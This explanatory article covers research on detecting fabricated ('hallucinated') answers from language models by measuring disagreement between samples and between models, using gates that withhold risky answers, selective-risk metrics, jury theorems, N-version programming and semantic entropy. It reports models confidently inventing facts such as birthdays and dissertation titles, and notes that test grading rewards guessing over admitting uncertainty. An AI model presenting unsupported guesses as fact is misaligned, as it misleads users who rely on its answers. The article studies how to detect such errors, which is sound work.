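# Disagreement between language models as a warning of fabricated answers, and its use in gates before generation

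## Fabrication, instability and the point at which an answer can be withheld

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by computing one small piece of text after another. When a question calls for a fact that the model never learned, or learned badly, it often produces a fluent and specific answer anyway. This is fabrication, which researchers usually call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes it partly to grading. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure. Because an invented answer has little learned information behind it, it may change when somebody asks again or tries a different model. Researchers have studied such changes as a warning sign, and some systems use them in a gate, a rule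 that decides whether the user gets an answer at all.

In an invented example, somebody asks a model ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, what year the lighthouse on a small island opened. Four answers are 1887, three are 1891, and the other three are 1868, 1879 and 1902. Three other models, asked once each, answer 1874, 1891 and 1910. The island's records give the year as 1883, so all thirteen answers are wrong.

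The scatter among the first ten answers is within-model instability, which is variation in meaning among one model's answers to the same question. Differences in wording do not count, so "1887" and "It opened in 1887" are the same answer. The scatter across the four models is cross-model disagreement. Researchers measure it either by how much the models' answers differ in meaning or by how low a probability one model assigns to the text of another's answer (its "surprise").

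Real cases look much the same. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three models for the title of his dissertation and got three different titles, which the models attributed to Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. No model gave the right title or year.

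One model can give several answers because it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the system then samples, or randomly draws, a token using those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly sampling favours the more likely tokens. If p is a token's original probability, the system draws it with a probability proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose that a year is a single token and that the lighthouse model's probabilities match its ten answers, with 40% for 1887, 30% for 1891 and 10% for each of the others. At temperature 1, the system draws each year with these probabilities. The chance of 1887 rises to 57% at 0.5 and about 95% at 0.1. Ten answers drawn at 0.1 would nearly all agree but would still be wrong. Any measurement of instability therefore depends on the temperature. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language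 models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten answers at temperature 1 to measure variation, and graded one more, drawn at 0.1, as the model's best answer.

### Fabrication and error

A fabrication is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Many errors are not fabrications, such as a hedged guess that turns out wrong, a refusal to answer that earns no credit, or a right answer that the grading program rejects because its wording differs from the key. Counting errors are a borderline case. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues class this as a hallucination, although the model was not missing any outside fact, since the word was in the question.

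A fabricated answer can also score as correct. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes correctly names KRAS G12C as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D. The model may have no more basis for the right answer than for the wrong one.

The vocabulary is a trap. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with details as irrelevant as the random seed, and they set these apart from errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, follows that usage and treats "fabrication" in short question answering as another name for the same thing. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*,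 reserve "confabulation" for a confident error that stays wrong under every rewording and setting they try. The sotorasib answer, right on some attempts, would be a "semantic illusion" in their scheme. (Yarin Gal is an author of both the 2024 and the 2026 paper.)

If a fabrication is defined as an answer that varies when the question is repeated, then instability predicts fabrication by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The claim that instability predicts fabrication can be tested only if the definition also covers false answers that a model gives every time.

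Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every evaluation judges statements against an assumed reference "world", such as a knowledge base or a source document, and should name it. In most experiments on instability, that world is an answer key. Researchers grade a model's replies to questions with known answers and use the wrong ones as a proxy for fabrications. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, define a hallucination as any nonfactual content and test their detectors on six question sets that include school arithmetic and multiple choice. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their tests score wrong answers of every sort, including consistent errors that their method cannot catch, and therefore call their results a lower bound.

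The stand-in can also make a detector look good for finding answers in which the model already admits doubt. Kim and colleagues labelled questions that two mid-sized models got wrong. When they added an instruction allowing the models to say "I don't know", the share of those questions on which a model expressed doubt rose from 2% to 32%. Seven detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest average scores to these questions, where the user could already see the model's doubt in the answer. Few studies separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty. In an audit of papers with "hallucination" in the title, Kim and colleagues found that 35% define the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should keep the two apart, and four said they had done so.

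### Scoring a warning

A detector gives each answer a risk score. Six invented questions illustrate how researchers judge such scores. The score is the share of ten sampled answers that differ from the most common one, so the lighthouse question, with six such answers, scores 0.6. In each row, the last two columns describe a gate that lets the model answer that question and every question above it, and blocks the rest.

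| Question | Risk score | Most common answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Portugal | 0.0 | right | 17% | 0% |
| Author of a famous quip | 0.1 | wrong | 33% | 50% |
| Date of a well-known battle | 0.2 | right | 50% | 33% |
| Length of a river | 0.3 | right | 67% | 25% |
| Opening of the lighthouse | 0.6 | wrong | 83% | 40% |
| Title of an obscure dissertation | 0.8 | wrong | 100% | 50% |

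The most common summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Three wrong and three right answers make nine pairs. The wrong answers about the lighthouse and the dissertation each score higher than all three right answers, so six pairs are in the correct order. The model confidently credits the quip to the wrong person, and that answer scores higher only than the one about the capital of Portugal, which adds a seventh pair. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78.

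AUROC describes a ranking, but a gate needs a cut-off. Performance at that cut-off is measured by coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the standard formal definitions. It pairs an answering rule f with a selection rule g, where g(x) is 1 if the system answers question x and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the expected value of g(x), and selective risk is the expected loss of f(x) over the questions where g(x) = 1. In practice, according to *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), g usually compares a score with a threshold, and the system answers when the score is at or below it.

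With a threshold of 0.5, the invented system answers four of the six questions and gets one wrong. Its coverage is 67%, and its selective risk is 25%, down from 50% with no gate. Making the threshold stricter raises the risk at first. At 0.15, the system withholds two of the right answers but still shows the wrong one, the quip, so half of the answers it shows are false.

The same AUROC can correspond to very different selective risks. If right answers were ten times as common, with the same scores, the AUROC would still be 0.78, but the gate at 0.5 would answer 31 of 33 questions and get one wrong, a selective risk of about 3%. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports operating points alongside AUROC for this reason. On a set of science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that checked its own answers had an error rate of 27.1% at 80% coverage, against 36.9% with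 a simpler score. The share of questions it could answer while keeping errors to 10% rose from 0.9% with the simpler score to 46.3% with self-checking.

A low error rate means little without the coverage, which is the share of questions a model answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. Out of all questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and just under 5% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Withholding answers at random would also reduce the number of false answers. Zhang and colleagues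 therefore compare methods at equal coverage, and any claim that a gate "reduces hallucinations" should be tested the same way.

Where to set the threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the option to refuse back to Chow, who in 1970 worked out rules for weighing errors against refusals. In the simplest version, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a refusal has a penalty of c, and a right answer has none, so the system should answer only when the chance of error is below c. This rule requires an actual probability of error, and a disagreement score of 0.1 can't be treated as a 10% chance of error until somebody has checked it against graded answers.

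### Where a system can step in

A system can intervene from the prompt alone, after it has written hidden drafts, or after it has a finished answer.

A pre-generation gate makes its decision from the prompt alone, before the model generates any of the answer. It can use the question and, if the operator has access to the model's internals, the activations (the numbers inside the network) produced as the model processes the question. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) note that such a gate lets the system abstain, look up documents or pass the question to another model without first generating an answer that it would discard.

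A pre-display gate checks an answer after the model writes it but before the user sees it. In the lighthouse example, the system would generate its ten drafts, find that six differ from the most common answer, and withhold the date. Bouchard and Chauhan compared each original response with 15 further ones, though they note that fewer are enough in practice. The user has to wait for the drafts, and the operator has to pay for them. Agreement among the drafts is also weaker evidence than it may look, because they all come from one model. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks such agreement below agreement with a well-sourced outside record.

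A check on a finished answer needs only that one answer. It may use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which require no extra generation, or ask another model for a verdict. The system can still block an answer it has held back, but it can only flag or correct one that the user has already seen. Bouchard and Chauhan also suggest sending low-confidence answers to a human reviewer, which makes better use of the reviewer's time than random spot checks.

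At any of these points, a system can withhold part of an answer instead of all of it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* observes that when a single date is missing, a second search or a qualified partial answer may save the rest. A user who wants the lighthouse's history loses little if only the year is missing.

A gate that runs before generation cannot compare a model's samples or the answers of different models, because those must be generated first. It can use instability only through a predictor trained beforehand, on other questions, to predict either the instability or the errors that go with it. The usual predictor is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations.

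Miftakhova and Zaytsev train their probe to predict errors. They draw ten answers to each training question at temperature 1 and use the share that are wrong as the target, which estimates the model's probability of answering that question wrongly. They also describe earlier probes by Kossen and colleagues that predict semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the meanings of sampled answers vary. If nine of ten samples credit a quip to the same wrong person and the tenth names a different wrong person, the error target is 1.0 but the disagreement score is 0.1. A probe trained to predict disagreement would let that question through, while one trained to predict errors could stop it if the activations carry some trace of the mistake. Both kinds of probe work without an answer to inspect, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev accept that some uncertainty cannot be resolved under that condition.

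The case for an early gate built on instability thus depends on whether instability still predicts fabrication when the false answers that a model repeats are counted. It also depends on whether withholding answers based on a forecast, before any answer exists, spares users enough falsehoods to justify the good answers they lose.

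## Theory: when disagreement implies error, and when agreement implies truth

When a question has only one right answer, two models that answer it differently cannot both be right, regardless of who built them or what text they were trained on. If one model answers that a lighthouse opened in 1887 and another answers 1891, at least one is wrong. Agreement alone doesn't show that the answer is correct. Both models may have learned the date from a good source, but they may also have learned the same mistake or made the same guess. Deciding among these explanations requires an assumption about how errors arise.

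The proof from disagreement also requires that the question have only one right answer. A model asked ten times to name a town in Portugal may name ten different towns and be right every time. A loosely worded question can also have more than one right answer. If a keeper first lit the lamp in 1883 and a minister held the opening ceremony in 1884, two models asked when the lighthouse opened could give different years and each be right about a different event. Even when only one answer can be right, disagreement does not show which answer is wrong, and all of them may be.

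### What agreement between two models is worth

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of questions correctly. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer they agree on is right equals the share of questions both answer correctly divided by the share on which they agree.

Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly and err independently, so that one model's mistake on a question makes the other's no more likely. Both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If two wrong answers coincide 10% of the time, the models agree on a wrong answer for 0.9% of questions, and an agreed answer is right with probability 49/49.9, or about 98%.

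Suppose each model is still right on 70% of questions, but the two tend to err on the same ones. Both are wrong on 20% of questions, and in 60% of those cases they give the same wrong answer. An answer they agree on is then right only about 83% of the time.

| Share of questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 60% |
| Exactly one right | 42% | 20% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 8.1% | 8% |
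| Both wrong, same answer | 0.9% | 12% |
| **What an observer can conclude** | | |
| Agreed answer is right | 98% | 83% |
| First model is right, given disagreement | 42% | 36% |

If r is the share of questions on which both models are right, w the share on which both are wrong, and c the chance that two wrong answers coincide, an agreed answer is right with probability r/(r + wc). Agreement is less reliable in the correlated case mainly because c is higher. If the models were both wrong on 20% of questions but their wrong answers still coincided only 10% of the time, an agreed answer would be right about 97% of the time. Yes-or-no questions are the worst case because two wrong answers always coincide, so even with independent errors an agreed answer is right only about 84% of the time.

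A gate can show the first model's answer only when the second model agrees. If the models' errors are independent, the gate withholds 97% of the first model's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. If their errors are correlated, it withholds 60% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. Correlation therefore raises coverage from 50% to 72% and selective risk from about 2% to 17%. An operator with no answer key would see only that the correlated models agree more often, and might well prefer them.

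### Juries and common causes

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for trusting agreement, his jury theorem. It concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If every voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the voters err independently, then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three voters is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of eleven about 92%.

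The weakest assumption is that the votes are independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, voters who don't influence each other can still make correlated errors, because their votes have common causes. For example, jurors who vote in secret may all have heard the same lying witness. Language models from different companies answer separately, but much of their training text overlaps, and a false statement in that text can lead to errors in all of them.

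One repair is to assume only that votes are independent once their common causes are fixed. Given the witness the jurors heard, for example, one juror's mistake carries no further information about another's. But the other premise, that each voter is more often right than wrong, then fails on questions where the shared evidence misleads, because voters are usually wrong on those. Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that no single notion of probability justifies both premises.

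A later version of the theorem allows for this. It requires only that voters tend to be competent, meaning that helpful circumstances are more common than equally misleading ones. Larger groups are still more accurate on average, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the shared facts point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way. Suppose that training text steers every model towards the truth on 85% of two-option questions and away from it on the rest. As more models were added, the accuracy of their majority vote would approach 85%. On the misleading questions, adding models makes the majority less accurate. If each model is right 30% of the time on those questions, the majority is right 22% of the time with three models and about 8% with eleven.

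Philosophers have debated whether agreement between dependent sources counts as evidence when a novice must choose between experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, opposed simply counting how many experts take each side, on the principle that agreement adds nothing when the sources are not independent. *When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that such counting is often a bad idea but denies that the principle holds in general.

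The correlated pair of models supports the rejection, at least for partial dependence. The second model agrees with the first in 60 of every 70 cases where the first is right (86%), but in only 12 of every 30 where it is wrong (40%). Agreement is about 2.1 times as likely when the first answer is true as when it is false, and it raises the probability that the answer is true from 70% to 83%. With independent errors, the ratio is about 23. The ratio falls to 1, and agreement adds nothing, only when the second model is as likely to repeat a false answer as a true one, as a copy of the first model would be.

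If dependence is a matter of degree, the choice of the second source matters more than the number of sources. *Value of independence between experts* argues that independence is valuable because it brings variety. Groups that bring a wider range of critical viewpoints to a hypothesis are less likely to accept it in error. For language models, this suggests that adding a second model that was trained on different text or works differently is better than running a closely related model several more times.

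### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Some systems used just two versions and acted on disagreement alone. For example, train signals around Gothenburg turned red when two control programs gave different results. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

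*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports Knight and Leveson's 1984 test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

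Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If they had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead this happened on 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance. Shared teaching isn't an obvious explanation either, since many joint failures involved programs from both universities.

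Some of the causes were ordinary oversights. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second case. One of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. But a shared misunderstanding did not always make programs fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unsafe with limited numerical precision, yet this fault made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

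The experiment counted failures on the same input, whether or not the wrong outputs matched. In the terms of the Bayes example, it showed that w can be much larger than independence predicts, but it did not measure c. Some earlier experiments on N-version programming had also found shared faults, but their designs did not allow a statistical test of independence. Two others assumed independence and treated an output as correct whenever both versions agreed, so they could have missed shared errors. Using agreement between language models in place of an answer key is the same mistake.

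Knight and Leveson tested one small application and concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independent model predicts. Some of its proponents attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, where failures are too rare to count. Language models get factual questions wrong far more often, so researchers can measure their joint errors with an ordinary answer key. Whether program versions fail independently is also of practical interest again because language models have made it cheap to produce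 many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

### Disagreement as an estimate of the error rate

Under one condition, the rate at which two models disagree equals their error rate on average. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image-recognition networks of the same design and counted how often the two gave an image different labels. If each network mislabels a share e of the images, their disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0 (identical mistakes) to 2e (mistakes on entirely different images). In practice, the disagreement rate was close to e.

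On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, pairs of networks with different training images and different starting values had an average error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of the test images. When the two networks saw the same training images in a different order, the error was 33.5% and the disagreement was 30.2%, so disagreement slightly understated error when the networks shared training data. Counting disagreements doesn't require labels, so the method could estimate accuracy on unlabelled test images.

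Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. A system is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Here the system is the population of networks that the training procedure could produce, and the probability of a label is the share of networks that assign it. In a two-class problem, take the images that 80% of networks label "cat" and 20% label "dog". Two networks drawn at random disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If the population is calibrated, 80% of these images are cats, and a random network mislabels 20% of them. The other 20% are dogs, and a random network mislabels 80% of those. The error rate is therefore also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The same calculation works at every level of confidence, so the disagreement and error rates are equal over the whole set. The theorem requires calibration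 for every class, or on average over the classes, not just for the most popular label.

The proof also covers one calibrated model sampled twice. The lighthouse model gives its answers probabilities of 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%, so two draws differ 72% of the time. If the model is calibrated, a single draw should also be wrong on 72% of questions with that pattern of probabilities. On the lighthouse question itself, every draw is wrong. The two rates are equal on average across questions, because those with more error than disagreement balance those with less, but a gate must decide about one question at a time.

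Even when the disagreement rate is close to the error rate, many agreed answers can be false. The two models in the correlated pair disagree on 28% of questions and are each wrong on 30%, yet 17% of the answers they agree on are false.

The condition is also hard to check. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that the disagreement rate is the error that the system's own probabilities predict. The theorem therefore reduces to the claim that predicted error equals actual error when the predictions are sound. Checking whether they are sound on a new set of questions requires labels, and with labels the error can be measured directly instead of estimated from disagreement. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this circularity.

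Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and worse still on images from a different source. The error estimate from disagreement therefore has the weakest support in the cases where a warning would matter most. But actual error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration theory does not explain. Disagreement may therefore be useful for ranking groups of cases by error rate, even when it gets the rate itself wrong.

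It is doubtful that chatbots are calibrated. Kalai and colleagues cite results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training, on a large body of text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. Lowering the sampling temperature also changes the probabilities. The theorem would not apply to disagreements between models from different companies even if one of them were perfectly calibrated, because these models are not random draws from one training procedure.

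### Why some fabrications scatter and others repeat

A model has little evidence about a fact that its training text rarely mentions. Kalai and colleagues analyse the extreme case of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where one person's date can't be worked out from other people's. They show that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. A model that can't distinguish a stranger's true birthday from the 364 false ones will therefore produce false ones if it answers.

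They then give a minimum error rate for a base model, meaning one that has been through only the first stage of training. It depends on the singleton rate s, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text. Facts that appear once indicate how many never appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. With N training examples and at least m possible wrong answers to each question, the error rate is, with probability of at least 99%, no lower than

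s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures one kind of miscalibration. For birthdays, m is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point, and with a billion examples the third is about the same. If 20% of the examples state a birthday found nowhere else, a well-calibrated base model should get at least 19% or so of birthdays wrong. A model can escape the bound by answering "I don't know" often enough, but it then stops being calibrated in this sense.

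The theorem concerns how often a model errs, and explaining why its wrong answers vary takes a further step. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. For a birthday that could equally be any of 365 dates, the average penalty is 5.9 if the model spreads the probability evenly, and about 8.2 if it puts 90% on one arbitrary date and spreads the rest. Training therefore pushes a model with no information about the date towards an even spread, so its answers should change from one attempt to the next. Two such models would name the same wrong date less than 0.3% of the time, so c in the Bayes formula is tiny and agreement is strong evidence that the answer is correct.

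In practice, a model rarely lacks all relevant information. A model trained on text about many lighthouses may have learned that most date from the nineteenth century, which narrows its guesses and makes chance agreement more likely. Later training or a low temperature can also concentrate the guesses on one date. Rare facts should produce scattered answers more often than common ones do, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this for a particular question.

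Misconceptions, by contrast, can lead models to agree on a wrong answer. Suppose that 80% of the texts about a famous quip credit the wrong person and 20% the right one. A model that learns these proportions accurately gives the wrong name with probability 80% at temperature 1 and about 94% at temperature 0.5. Other models trained on similar text will do much the same. Kalai and colleagues list such copying as "garbage in, garbage out" but don't analyze it formally, because they think it obvious that false training data misleads a language model just as it misleads a classifier. They note that later training reduces some common misconceptions.

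Models can also share an error that doesn't come from their training text. When Kalai and colleagues asked models to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly as DeepSeek-V3, probably partly because models read text in tokens (here D, EEP, SEE and K) instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. Adding it to the group would break up a false agreement that more models like the other three would only strengthen.

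### What a model's own probabilities leave out

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the matter itself, as with a coin toss or a question that has several acceptable answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as not knowing when the lighthouse opened. More knowledge can remove only epistemic uncertainty. Kirsch and Gal define epistemic uncertainty more technically, as a model's uncertainty about its own predicted probabilities, and point out that a disagreement rate mixes the two kinds.

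Comparing models can partly separate aleatoric uncertainty from missing knowledge. Suppose ten models predict a coin toss, and each gives heads and tails equal probability. Ten other models answer the lighthouse question, and five are certain of 1887 while five are certain of 1891. One answer from each model will split about evenly in both cases. If each model answers several times, its coin answers will vary, as aleatoric uncertainty predicts, but its lighthouse answers will stay the same. The lighthouse answers differ only between models, which is a sign of missing knowledge that sampling a single model would not have shown. If all ten models were certain of 1887, however, neither repeated sampling nor comparing models would show any uncertainty, even though the date would still be wrong.

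A score that uses only one model's output probabilities cannot always separate true answers from false ones. The lighthouse on the island might have opened in 1887, or it might have opened in 1883 and a clerk wrote down 1887. If all the surviving text is the same in both cases, then so are the model trained on it, the probabilities it computes, and any score calculated from them. Yet the answer "1887" is true in the first case and false in the second.

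The same thing happens between different questions in the real world. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to Lisbon as the capital of Portugal and 95% to the wrong author of a quip, with the remaining 5% spread identically. Its entropy, top probability and expected agreement among samples are then equal for both questions. Fitting such a score to graded answers can show that, for example, 12% of answers at this level are false, but not which ones.

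Such scores can still be useful despite this argument, to the extent that models are less confident when they are wrong, as they should be about rare facts. Some other tests that involve only one model also remain possible. A follow-up question may distinguish a truth from a falsehood that had equal probability at first. A probe that reads the model's activations can also use information beyond the output probabilities, and its training on graded answers adds knowledge from outside the model. But these methods rely on regularities that may not hold for a new question, and they too would give identical results in the two histories of the lighthouse.

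Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, makes a related point mathematically by comparing a model with a stronger reference model. For each possible next token, δ (a different quantity from the δ of Kalai and colleagues) is the logarithm of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the reference model's. If the model gives a date 90%, δ is about 4.5 when the reference gives it 1% and 0 when the reference also gives it 90%, though the model's own confidence is the same in both cases. Chakrabarti splits the average of δ² into the square of δ's mean and the variance of δ, which he calls risk, and argues that nobody can determine the risk from the model's own probabilities.

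Strictly, that means the model's probabilities don't determine the risk. The two can still move together, and Chakrabarti finds that the model's entropy and the risk both jump at the start of a fabrication. The entropy then falls by half within one token, while the risk takes three to five tokens to fall that far. The model has already begun a false claim and continues fluently from it. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another than on the first in a run, and these later fabrications were almost four times as common. A detector that measures variation among samples would therefore give weaker warnings on most of the false claims in those runs.

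The reference model supplies information that the first model lacks, but it can also be wrong. If both models have learned the same misattributed quip, δ is close to zero, and the comparison gives no warning that the first model's confidence is misplaced.

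## Experiments that ask one model the same question many times

Asking one model the same question several times is simpler than consulting a second model, which is not always available. If a model with little evidence about a fact spreads its guesses over many answers, repeated sampling should reveal this without an answer key, a search engine or access to the model's internals. Since 2023, researchers have tested this idea on trivia, biographies, school arithmetic and other material. Variation among the answers predicts errors fairly well on ordinary trivia questions, but little better than guessing on one set of questions designed to mislead models.

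### Checking a biography against its redrafts

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, asked GPT-3, then among the best models available, to write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, mostly people. They chose subjects with long Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure ones. Annotators judged 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33% partly inaccurate and 40% entirely hallucinated. Flagging every sentence as at least partly inaccurate would therefore have been correct 73% of the time.

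For each passage, Manakul and colleagues sampled 20 more at temperature 1 and compared every sentence of the original with them. They tried five kinds of comparison. One of the simplest gives a sentence a high risk score if it contains a word that rarely appears in the samples. Another uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence. In the version that worked best, they gave a chat model one sample at a time and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the sample supported the sentence. The risk score is the share of samples for which the model answered no. If five of the 20 samples support a sentence that gives a birth year, that sentence scores 0.75.

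Manakul and colleagues measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, not the AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags. The area is roughly the average precision as the detector flags more sentences. A random score gets the base rate, here 73 out of 100, so the baseline for these results is 73 rather than the 50 used for AUROC.

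| Risk score | All inaccurate sentences | Entirely hallucinated sentences in partly true passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| Best score from GPT-3's own token probabilities | 87.5 | 38.9 |
| Samples, with contradiction classifier | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| Samples, with chat model | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| Wikipedia's opening paragraph, with chat model | 93.6 | 65.3 |

The second column of figures comes from a harder test, which leaves out 32 entirely fabricated passages. In the last row, the chat model checked each sentence against a real reference text instead of GPT-3's own samples. This barely helped over the whole collection but added 12 points in the harder test. Samples may therefore be nearly as good as a reference text for recognising a wholly invented biography, but clearly worse when a passage mixes invention with fact.

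Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation between the scores and the annotators' ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Manakul and colleagues also scored GPT-3's sentences by how improbable their words were under a second model, LLaMA-30B. The average improbability scored 75.4, little better than chance. They suspected that models differ so much in phrasing that one model can assign low probability even to another's ordinary words.

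### Semantic entropy, step by step

For short answers to questions, *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed a single measure of how much the model's meaning varies. This measure, semantic entropy, is the entropy of the sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and higher when they are spread more widely across different meanings.

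Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can vary its wording without changing its answer. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Combining the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

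To compute semantic entropy for the lighthouse question, the operator first samples ten answers from the model with the same prompt, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.

Another program then tests whether pairs of answers entail each other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "It opened in 1887" and "The opening was in 1887" entail each other, so they belong in one group. "It opened in 1887" also entails "It opened in the 1880s", but not the reverse, so those two answers go in separate groups. The program reads each answer together with the question, because "1887" is not a statement on its own. It only has to compare a new answer with one member of each existing group, so ten answers need at most 45 comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model for this step. On 300 hand-labelled examples, it was right 92.7% of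 the time for one question set and 95.5% for another.

The last step is to compute the entropy,

−Σ p ln p

where p is the share of the samples in a group and the sum runs over all the groups. With natural logarithms, the result is in units called nats.

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Contribution of each group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 | 0.80 |
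| 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 (the lighthouse) | 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.23 + 0.23 + 0.23 | 1.42 |
| All different | ten times 0.23 | 2.30 |

An entropy of 0.80 is equivalent to about 2.2 equally common answers, and the lighthouse score to about four.

Farquhar and colleagues developed this version, which counts samples, for GPT-4 because they had no access to the model's probabilities. The original version weights each group by the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in it. The two versions performed about equally well in the team's tests.

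Ten samples give only a rough estimate of entropy. The estimate cannot exceed 2.30, so a model with ten possible answers may score the same as one with a thousand. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time will give it ten times in a row in about 35% of trials, and its estimated entropy will then be zero.

### How well semantic entropy predicts errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of openly available models, with about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. The models had to answer TriviaQA's trivia questions from memory, while CoQA supplies a passage that contains the answer. The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, correctly answered 51% of the TriviaQA questions and 82% of the CoQA questions.

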